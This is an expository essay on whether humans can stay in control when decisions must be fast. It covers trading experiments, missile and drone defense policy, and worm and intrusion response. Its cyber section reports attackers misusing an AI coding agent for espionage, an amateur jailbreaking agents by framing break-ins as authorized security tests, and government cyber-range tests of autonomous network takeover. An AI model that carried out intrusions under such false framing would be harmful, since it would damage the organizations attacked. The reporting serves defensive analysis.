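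Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four especially volatile months in 2008 and 2010. They attributed 68 percent to sweep orders and about 5 percent to exchanges' automatic routing, and could not classify the remaining 27.5 percent. In one case, in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 ms over 58 trades, then recovered immediately. The last 57 of those trades were marked as sweep orders.

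Johnson and colleagues argued against a regulatory cause because rises and falls were about equally common, whereas a faulty rule about crashes should produce mostly falls. But sweep orders can push a price in either direction, so that argument doesn't rule them out. Golub and colleagues better explain how most of these jumps happened, at least in the months they studied. But they had no data on who was trading either, and software probably sent most of the sweep orders, since they have to reach several exchanges almost simultaneously. Machines may well have done nearly all the trading in these jumps, but neither paper can show that people dropped out at 650 ms.

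### People and robots in one market

In a laboratory, researchers can record who trades with whom. *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* describes 24 small markets that Cartlidge and Cliff ran in March 2012 for a UK government project on computer trading. Each market lasted ten minutes and had six students and six trading programs, or robots. Three students and three robots were buyers, and the rest were sellers. Every student had a robot counterpart that received the same orders to fill. All the robots in a market paused equally long between actions, and this pause ranged from 0.1 to 10 seconds across the markets.

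If trading partners were random, half the trades would be between two people or between two robots. If the robots were shutting people out, the share of such trades would rise as the robots got faster. One student's screen crashed during a market, which left 23 usable runs.

| Robot's pause | Runs | Same-kind trades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% |
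| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% |

The share rose and was clearly above half with the fastest robots, but it did not change suddenly near human reaction time. The largest step came between 10 and 5 seconds, when a person still has plenty of time to act, though with so few runs the differences between neighboring rows may be partly chance. Even with the fastest robots, more than 41 percent of trades were between a person and a robot.

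Cartlidge and Cliff call their result tentative support for the transition that Johnson and colleagues proposed, but it supports a gradual separation better than a sharp boundary. The robots' pauses are also an imperfect measure of their speed, because any new order or trade woke them early. The markets were too simple to produce the sudden price jumps that prompted the experiment.

Being faster didn't always make the robots better traders. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) ran similar markets with 746 students and robots that acted about every second or every five seconds. When each side of the market had equal numbers of people and robots, the fast robots did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers. When all the robots were on one side and all the people on the other, both people and slow robots generally did better than the fast robots. Traders in these experiments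 were bargaining over a price, so waiting could get them a better one. Waiting can't get a trader a better price on a stale offer, because the price is fixed and the offer goes to whoever accepts it first.

### What traders still decide

People still make the decisions that can wait. A fund manager chooses which shares to sell, how many, and over what period. A program then splits these instructions, which MacKenzie calls a parent order, into many small child orders that other traders will find harder to detect. The manager doesn't have to be faster than other traders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage would add about $500 to the cost of selling $10 million of shares, much less than the manager could lose by choosing the wrong shares.

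At HFT firms, people decide which signals their programs should respond to, such as futures prices, changes in the order book or the price of the same share on another exchange. They also choose where to put their servers, and MacKenzie found fierce competition for good locations. HFT is less important in some markets. By his 2018 estimates, it made up only about a tenth of trading in currencies for near-immediate delivery and little of the trading in older US government bonds.

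Exchange staff can change the race for everyone without intervening in individual trades. When speculative triggering was flooding Eurex with useless messages, the exchange introduced the discard address in July 2020 and marked its price messages so that firms could recognize uninteresting ones sooner. The number of messages reaching its matching engines fell significantly. Eurex later added a mark distinguishing single-contract trades from larger ones, and speculative responses to single-contract trades also fell in several major futures.

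## Missile defense: a deadline set by the incoming weapon

A ship under attack has to destroy the missile before it arrives, so any time saved in one step is available for another, including a human decision. Unlike the ship, a trader has to beat rivals, and one who responds second gets nothing, however fast the response was.

### The time budget

The clock starts when the ship's radar first detects the missile. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the sea until it is fairly close. The distance at which it appears, in kilometers, is about

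*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar antenna and *h*₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57, but the air bends radar waves slightly downward, so they reach a little farther. With an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, the distance is 27.6 km. At 680 meters per second, twice the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship about 41 seconds later.

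The table below gives an invented example of how a fully automatic defense might use those seconds. The radar turns once every 4 seconds and needs three looks to plot the missile's path. Identifying the missile takes 2 seconds, and aiming and launching an interceptor takes another 2. The interceptor is as fast as the missile, so they meet halfway. The ship then needs 3 seconds to check whether the interceptor missed and to launch another. A gun covers the last 1.5 km.

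| Time | Event | Missile's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Missile appears over the horizon | 27.6 km |
| 8 s | Radar has established its path | 22.2 km |
| 12 s | First interceptor launches | 19.5 km |
| 26 s | First interceptor meets missile | 9.7 km |
| 29 s | Second interceptor launches | 7.7 km |
| 35 s | Second interceptor meets missile | 3.9 km |
| 38 s | Missile comes within range of the gun | 1.5 km |
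| 41 s | Missile hits the ship | 0 km |

If a person as fast as the careful guard in the earlier example has to approve the first launch, approval takes 780 ms on average, and the missile flies about 530 meters in that time. The ship still has time for both interceptors, because the first launch could wait almost 14 seconds before the second interceptor would meet the missile too late, inside the gun's range. The gun has much less time, because the missile crosses its range in 2.2 seconds. Waiting 780 ms for approval would use more than a third of that before the gun fired. Human reaction time is a serious obstacle by itself only in this last layer.

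In practice, approving a launch takes far longer than 780 ms. *Integrated Ship Defense* (2001), by Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, describes the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which they helped to develop, and gives 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual decision. In the example above, that delay would leave the ship no time to launch its second interceptor. In the paper's own example, a missile flying at about 930 meters per second appears 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away and hits the ship 20 seconds later, so a manual decision leaves 5 seconds for everything else. The paper doesn't break down the 15 seconds, but most of it is presumably spent reading displays, checking what the target is and talking to colleagues.

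Better equipment can also free up time. A rotating search radar may take several seconds to update a target's position, so the Navy's system passes important targets to a second radar that updates much more often. In the example, cutting the tracking time from 8 seconds to 4 would save about five times as much time as removing the careful guard's 780 ms.

### Several missiles at once

Losing one interceptor matters because no single shot is reliable. If each shot destroys its target with probability *p*, and the shots are independent, then

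chance of stopping one missile with *M* shots = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

chance of stopping all *N* missiles = (chance of stopping one)^*N*

If *p* is 0.8, one shot stops a single missile 80 percent of the time and two shots stop it 96 percent of the time. Against four missiles, the chance of stopping them all is 85 percent with two shots at each and 41 percent with one. A 15-second wait for approval could therefore halve the ship's chance of escaping unharmed. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that a ship typically needs three attempts at each missile, using some mix of interceptors, decoys and guns.

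More missiles also mean more decisions. The operator in the example has almost 14 seconds to approve the first launches. If each approval takes 5 seconds, that is enough time for two missiles, and a third would get only one interceptor. More operators could share the work, but agreeing on who handles which missile also takes time.

### Who does what in four systems

The Phalanx gun automatically handles every step from searching to firing. During a burst, its radar follows both the target and the gun's own shells, and the gun uses the gap between them to correct its aim. These corrections happen too fast for a person to take part, so the crew mainly chooses the mode. A land-based version had made more than 100 interceptions at bases in Iraq by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

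Active protection systems on armored vehicles, such as Israel's Trophy, have even less time. They detect an incoming rocket or missile by radar and destroy it close to the vehicle. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 meters away at an average speed of 200 meters per second arrives in half a second, too soon for a person to make a careful decision. The crew can decide when to switch the system on, which matters because an interception can injure soldiers walking nearby.

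With the Ship Self-Defense System, the crew can set each weapon separately to automatic or semi-automatic. In one example from Prengaman and colleagues, the missiles and the gun are automatic, while decoys are semi-automatic. An automatic weapon needs some way to avoid firing at radar clutter, so the system keeps a score for every object it tracks:

score = log₁₀(average number of hours between false tracks of this quality)

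A track has a score of 1.38 if tracks of its kind turn out to be false once in 24 hours. Each further detection raises the score, and each missed detection lowers it. The system fires when the score reaches a threshold, provided the target meets conditions that officers have set beforehand. The score works much like the running total in the drift-diffusion model, with the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Officers who expect a heavy attack can choose a lower threshold, which makes the weapon faster but more likely to fire at a false track.

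The Navy's thresholds also depend on whether a person will check the result. Its designers accept false recommendations to an operator a hundred times as often as false automatic missile launches, though the actual rates are secret. Removing the person therefore doesn't save all the time that person would have taken, because the machine needs some of it to collect more evidence.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, defends a large area, often including other ships. Its crew can choose among several modes. In some, a person decides whether to fire. In the most automatic, called Auto-Special, the system fires at any target that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. The crew needs this range because it may have many minutes to deal with a distant aircraft but less than one to deal with a missile flying just above the sea.

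### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system with a very different job and the first operational US system against ballistic missiles. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, that the company had adapted Patriot's rules for engaging targets from Safeguard.

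The Army briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s. Once the system had permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this a reasonable choice for a system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when people would accept a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where objects are more numerous and harder to tell apart. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use its automatic mode. Hawley says Patriot had the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

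Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 its crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Radar can detect a ballistic missile from far away because the missile flies so high, but Patriot can reach it only near the end of its fall. A warhead falling at 1,500 meters per second covers its last 20 km in 13 seconds. Hawley judges such an engagement too short and too complex for a person to approve its steps.

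Hawley also criticizes the automatic mode because operators can stop it but have few ways to influence its choices while it runs. Moving the decision to someone more senior causes delay. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled their operations, began to require its own authorization for every shot. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission.

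### Aircraft leave more time but are harder to identify

An airliner at 10,000 meters comes over the horizon of a ship's radar antenna, mounted 20 meters above the water, when it is about 430 km away. At 250 meters per second, it needs 29 minutes to reach the ship. Even if the radar picks it up at only 150 km, the crew has 10 minutes. An attack aircraft flying at 50 meters comes over the horizon at about 48 km, which leaves the crew roughly three minutes.

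The crew may well need those minutes to identify an aircraft. Missiles are easier to recognize, because almost nothing harmless flies just above the sea at twice the speed of sound, and a ballistic missile follows a distinctive path. But an airliner and a bomber can fly at the same height and speed. To tell them apart, people may need flight schedules, radio calls or news of what happened that morning, which radar doesn't supply. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and his early studies suggested that the system's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft.

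Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) surveys 28 air defense systems and examines in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. It argues that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them little to do in normal times and an extremely complex task in a crisis. In the paper's view, operators control a system only if they understand how it picks targets, know what is going on around them and can question its choices. Reacting faster would not meet any of these conditions. The detailed cases are all failures, so they can show how supervision breaks down but not how often it works.

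### What US policy allows

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a person in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets.

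Three senior officials normally must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Supervised defenses against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from the review if they protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base. The directive's glossary defines neither kind of attack, but the terms correspond to the ship example, where time runs out because a missile is too fast or because there are too many missiles.

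In 2012 the Department of Defense applied the exemption to fixed defenses of crewed bases and to weapons on board crewed platforms. The 2023 text also covers networked weapons located away from the place they protect, and the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

A supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum time for them to do so. A gun that finishes its burst in two seconds could arguably qualify, if the damage from one mistaken burst is acceptable and the operator can prevent a second.

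These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and required a yearly review. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

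Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene and give their controllers adequate data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a record of failures and near misses. The House version was less detailed, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's rules would pass.

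### Drone swarms

Drones strain human control mainly because many can arrive at once. An attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, which is plenty of time for one person to decide about one drone. At 15 seconds per decision, the same person can decide about at most six. If 40 drones arrive together, the person has only 2.5 seconds for each, and the defenders also need part of the 100 seconds to shoot.

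In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, said he wanted defenses that could identify a threat and choose the right weapon on their own. He expected drone swarms to soon be too large for current defenses, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He also wanted more sensors, intelligence and people.

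The US Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, an air defense system that can be mounted on a vehicle and combines radar and cameras with a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. In March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy. Automatic fire is riskier on land than in open water, where a ship's gun is less likely to hit bystanders.

The Pentagon has also tried to speed up the approvals that come before an engagement. In a November 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covers approvals to buy, field and employ these weapons, which can take far longer than any engagement. It does not cover approval of individual shots.

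People could stay in the loop against a swarm by approving targets in groups. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the targets, and the operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A particular swarm would seem to qualify, though a general class such as "all small drones" would not. One 15-second decision could then cover all 40 drones. But the operator would be judging the swarm as a whole and could easily miss a friendly drone among the others.

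## Network defense: attacks that spread while people decide

An attack on a computer network can do more damage with every second that the defenders wait, whereas a missile shot down 2 km from a ship has done no more harm than one shot down 20 km away. A computer worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, and each newly infected machine starts attacking others.

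Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *N*₀ is the number of infected machines at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. If defenders who could have stopped the spread act later by a time *s*, they end up with 2^(*s*/*d*) times as many infections. The cost of waiting therefore depends on how long the wait is compared with the doubling time. It also depends on when the wait comes, because two doublings turn 10 infections into 40 early on, but 10,000 into 40,000 later.

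### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the number would grow about 130-fold in a minute.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why the worm spread so fast. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to contact a machine and wait for a reply before it could attack. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000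 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. At those rates, each infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because victims also started attacking at once, the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds, close to the measured figure.

The Slammer worm's growth slowed after about three minutes, when its copies were competing for bandwidth and it had reached its full rate of more than 55 million infection attempts a second. It infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Its traffic led to canceled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call center near Seattle, even though the worm carried no destructive instructions.

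The table below uses the growth formula to show how much each worm's infections would multiply during various delays. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes.

| Delay | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 seconds (the careful guard's response) | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 15 seconds (a manual decision on a warship) | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 minute | 133 | 1.02 |
| 10 minutes | nearly all machines infected | 1.2 |
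| 1 hour | nearly all machines infected | 3.1 |

The time a person takes to see a signal and press a button makes little difference, even against Slammer. Network administrators needed much longer because they had to find out what was flooding their networks and how to block it. Many sites were filtering out the worm's packets within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider quick. The filtering relieved the congestion, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. An hour's delay against Code Red, by contrast, would have left time to save many machines.

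A worm could in principle spread faster than a person can react. In 2004, several of the same researchers simulated a "flash worm", whose author lists the vulnerable machines in advance so that no copy wastes time on random addresses. The simulated worm reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, according to *The math behind Flash Worms* on Granneman's blog.

### Floods, intruders and patches

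Other attacks give defenders anywhere from less than a minute to several months to respond. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks are among the shortest. In these attacks, many machines send so much traffic to a website or server that it can't serve its real users. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from DDoS attacks, counted 18.2 million at the network level in the third quarter of 2026, and 96 percent of them ended in under 10 minutes. Many attacks in the first half of the year lasted less than one minute, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026). Even very large attacks can be brief. In a campaign that began in December 2025 and peaked at a record 31.4 terabits per second, most of the attacks delivered between one and five billion packets a second, and 58 percent of those lasted one to two minutes,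 according to PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026).

The harm from a flood usually grows in proportion to its length. If defenders take five minutes to block a ten-minute flood, they prevent half of the outage, but if the flood lasts one minute, they prevent none. Cloudflare's systems block floods without human intervention. The company argues that this is necessary because most attacks end long before an analyst could see the alert. Its own figures support that conclusion for most floods, though it also profits from it. The number of attacks is a smaller obstacle than their length. If each decision took 15 seconds, about 34 people working without a break could decide on all of the roughly 8,200 attacks an hour, though usually too late. People do have time to deal with the longest floods, one of which lasted almost 50 hours.

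Intruders who want to steal data or hold a company to ransom usually take longer. They gain control of one machine, then move to others, looking for passwords that open more of the network. Breakout time is the time from the first foothold to the next machine or to higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, cites these figures in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026).

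CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and outsiders cannot inspect its data. Even if its 29-minute average is right, a few slow intruders could raise it considerably, so more than half may well move to another machine faster than that.

One person can easily make one decision in 29 minutes, but Hutchins points out that the whole organization has to respond in that time. An analyst checks the alert and declares an incident, other people review it, and someone then has to remove the intruder. In many companies, the security team can't remove the intruder itself, and the full process can take days. Suppose that checking takes 10 minutes, review 15 and removal 20. Software that checked alerts instantly would cut the total from 45 minutes to 35, which is still longer than the average intruder takes to move beyond the first machine.

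Patching, or installing a corrected version of flawed software, works on a longer timescale. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Slammer by July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. Administrators could install it in that time without reacting quickly, and patched machines were safe from the worm.

That kind of delay is becoming more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations in December 2026 to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Administrators also have more patches to install, because AI helps software makers find flaws. The project that maintains Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the operating system's core in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks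 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so administrators don't have to decide on each one separately. But they often want to test an update before installing it on important machines, and attackers can strike during that time.

### Automated containment

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on each computer. Nearly all such products can isolate a machine by themselves. Suppose an intruder controls an employee's laptop and wants the passwords stored in its memory. Automated containment then works like this:

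1. The intruder runs a tool that reads the part of the laptop's memory where Windows keeps login secrets.
2. The EDR software detects the attempt and matches it to a rule.
3. The software cuts the laptop off from the company's network and the internet, and locks the employee's account.
4. An analyst gets an alert, investigates, replaces any stolen passwords and reconnects the laptop.

Step 3 includes the account because the intruder may already have used its password elsewhere. Hutchins describes security teams that wipe the machine that raised the alert, not realizing the intruder has moved to another.

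If the company requires human confirmation, the analyst is in the loop and gets the alert before step 3, while the laptop is still connected. In the autonomous setting, the software isolates the laptop at once, and the analyst can only reverse this afterwards. Here the security team has decided beforehand, by writing a rule for all cases of this kind.

Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* recommends authorizing such responses in advance, which moves people from in the loop to on the loop. Splunk sells security software, but Hutchins, who scorns most vendors' claims about AI, also recommends automatic isolation for alerts that are rarely false. He argues that a company can always reconnect a laptop but can't undo a ransomware attack on its network.

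As with the archive's fire alarms, the better default depends on how common false alarms are and what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *L* the loss if an intruder gets away, *w* the chance that waiting for a person lets that happen, and *c* the cost of isolating a machine for no reason. Immediate isolation is the better policy if

*p* × *w* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

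assuming that it stops a real intruder every time. Suppose a successful intrusion costs $1 million, and waiting lets half of the intruders through. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, automatic isolation pays as long as more than about one alert in 1,000 is real. If the machine is a server that handles all the company's payments, and a mistaken shutdown costs $200,000, at least 29 percent of alerts have to be real. A company could therefore sensibly isolate laptops automatically and ask a person about the server, even if the software is equally accurate on both.

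The calculation leaves out some drawbacks. An intruder who knows the rule could deliberately trigger it and make the defenders shut down their own machines. False alarms are a problem for human confirmation too, because analysts have to read them all. Hutchins reports that some companies turn on every available alert, and the resulting backlog gives an intruder more than enough time.

Containment can also block legitimate traffic when the alarm is real. Slammer's packets were easy to block because they all went to one port, a numbered channel that few important services used. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, filtering could have done more damage than the worm. Administrators in 2003 could weigh that risk before they set up a filter, but they decided too late to save the machines. An automatic filter needs a rule about which traffic is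 too important to block.

More capable AI could make such judgments case by case. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has drawn up a blueprint for national defenses in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses, possibly without human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, is more cautious about what AI can do for defenders today. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker has to find a way in that works, but a defender who wants to disconnect a server may first need the agreement of everyone who depends on it. A faster machine doesn't remove that need unless those people have agreed in advance.

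### How far AI agents run intrusions

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on attackers who had misused its coding agent, Claude Code. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, from surveying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

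Anthropic had the records of what its agent did, and the report was embarrassing because it described misuse of the company's own product. But Anthropic also benefits if people think its models are powerful. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that nobody outside the company has corroborated the report, and considers another case better documented. In June 2026 the research group OALABS published full logs of how an amateur in Addis Ababa had used AI agents to break into at least fourteen companies. The amateur gave the agents very short instructions and presented each attack as an authorized security test.

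Controlled tests show more clearly what the strongest models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

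The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

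The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Nobody was defending the network, which is a more important limitation for the question of human speed. The test measured whether and how quickly the model could find a way through, but not whether a security team would have noticed and stopped it. Five hours is many times longer than even a slow human response, so defenders who got a clear alert in the first hour would have had time to discuss it. However, a full takeover takes longer than a first move to another machine, and the intruder could have done serious damage well before the end.

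At $50 a run, an attacker could also target a hundred companies for about $5,000, or attack the same company repeatedly. Each attack might be slow enough for a person to follow, but a security company monitoring many networks could face more of them than its analysts can handle.

### Is machine speed new?

In September 2026, Hutchins disputed the claim that AI has brought attacks to machine speed. He argued that attacks were already automated and that many were faster than anything a language model can do. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. WannaCry spread to at least 3 million computers in 2017. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Hutchins finds little evidence that AI explains the decline since then.

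Hutchins is clearly right about the history. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of 376 bytes, spread faster than any administrator on the internet could respond. CrowdStrike's breakout times are weaker evidence. Flyingpenguin points out that Hutchins accepts them but dismisses the company's figure of an 89 percent rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, although both come from the same interested source.

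Language models are also slow. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to assess attack data as long as his own article. In 20 seconds, Slammer would have multiplied its infections by five, and in 4.5 minutes it would already have reached its full scanning rate. A defensive AI that has to read and reason about each alert could therefore be too late to stop a fast worm, while a simple blocking rule might be in time. AI agents used for attack are better compared with human attackers than with worms. They do work that previously needed a skilled person at a keyboard, such as exploring an unfamiliar network and choosing the next step, so they only need to be quicker or cheaper than that person. They could also launch a conventional worm once they had found a flaw for it to use.

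Newer evidence has also overtaken Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare". On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used agent software originally designed for security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October. The NCSC gave no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear, but it is a government agency with no security product to sell.

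Hutchins also relied on Mythos Preview's failure in 7 of 10 attempts on an undefended network. He put the price of a successful attack at $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people instead. The Zero Energy results are far better, on a harder network and at much lower cost. Prices for less capable models have fallen as well. Each attempt at one of the institute's ranges, successful or not, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

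His main practical advice, that companies should prevent attacks rather than rely on reacting quickly, holds up better. Windows can move login secrets into a protected area where an intruder's tool can't read them. A company can give every machine a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't give access to the other machines, and it can stop employees' computers from connecting to each other directly. These measures work at any hour, whether or not anyone notices an alert.

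Patching machines in advance also gives people more time to respond. Slammer's doubling time depended on how many random addresses an infected machine had to try before it found a victim. If administrators had patched half of the vulnerable machines, each search would have taken twice as long, and the doubling time would have been 17 seconds instead of 8.5. Infections would then have multiplied by about 12 in a minute instead of 133. With 90 percent patched, the doubling time would have been 85 seconds, and infections would have multiplied by only about 1.6 in a minute.

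The NCSC's findings support Hutchins. The recent AI-driven attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency considers nearly all of the attacks preventable by standard good practice. The attackers' tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Zero Energy is a reason for caution, because its security controls were stronger and the models still found routes its designers had not intended. Good preparation may stop most of today's attackers but only slow down the most capable ones. A company that has slowed an intruder from minutes to hours still needs someone to notice the attack in that time and someone with the authority to disconnect the machine.

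## Failures with a person at the controls

If human control fails because decisions come too fast, people should do much better with minutes to decide instead of seconds. Several accidents in air defense and trading can be used to check this. In each, people could have refused or stopped the machine's action, and they usually had far longer than the 780 ms the careful guard needs for a judgment.

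### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

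Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The airliner's code was of a type that civilian aircraft use, but shortly after takeoff a crew member on the Vincennes also picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters were using, and announced an F-14. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) raises the possibility that the military code came from another plane. The query covers only a certain range of distances, and the operator has to move that range by hand to follow a target. This operator had left it over the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

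Other signs were ambiguous. The flight was 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure, and it was 3 or 4 miles from the center of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, which Rogers thought was unusual for an airliner. The aircraft was heading for the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings.

The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of it. He wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed the same. It was climbing, and the data Aegis had recorded were accurate. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

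Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and emphasized how little time there was to decide. He argued that the errors were not critical, since Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft on that course the same way as an F-14. Crowe was not a neutral judge. He had announced after the accident that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, but the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

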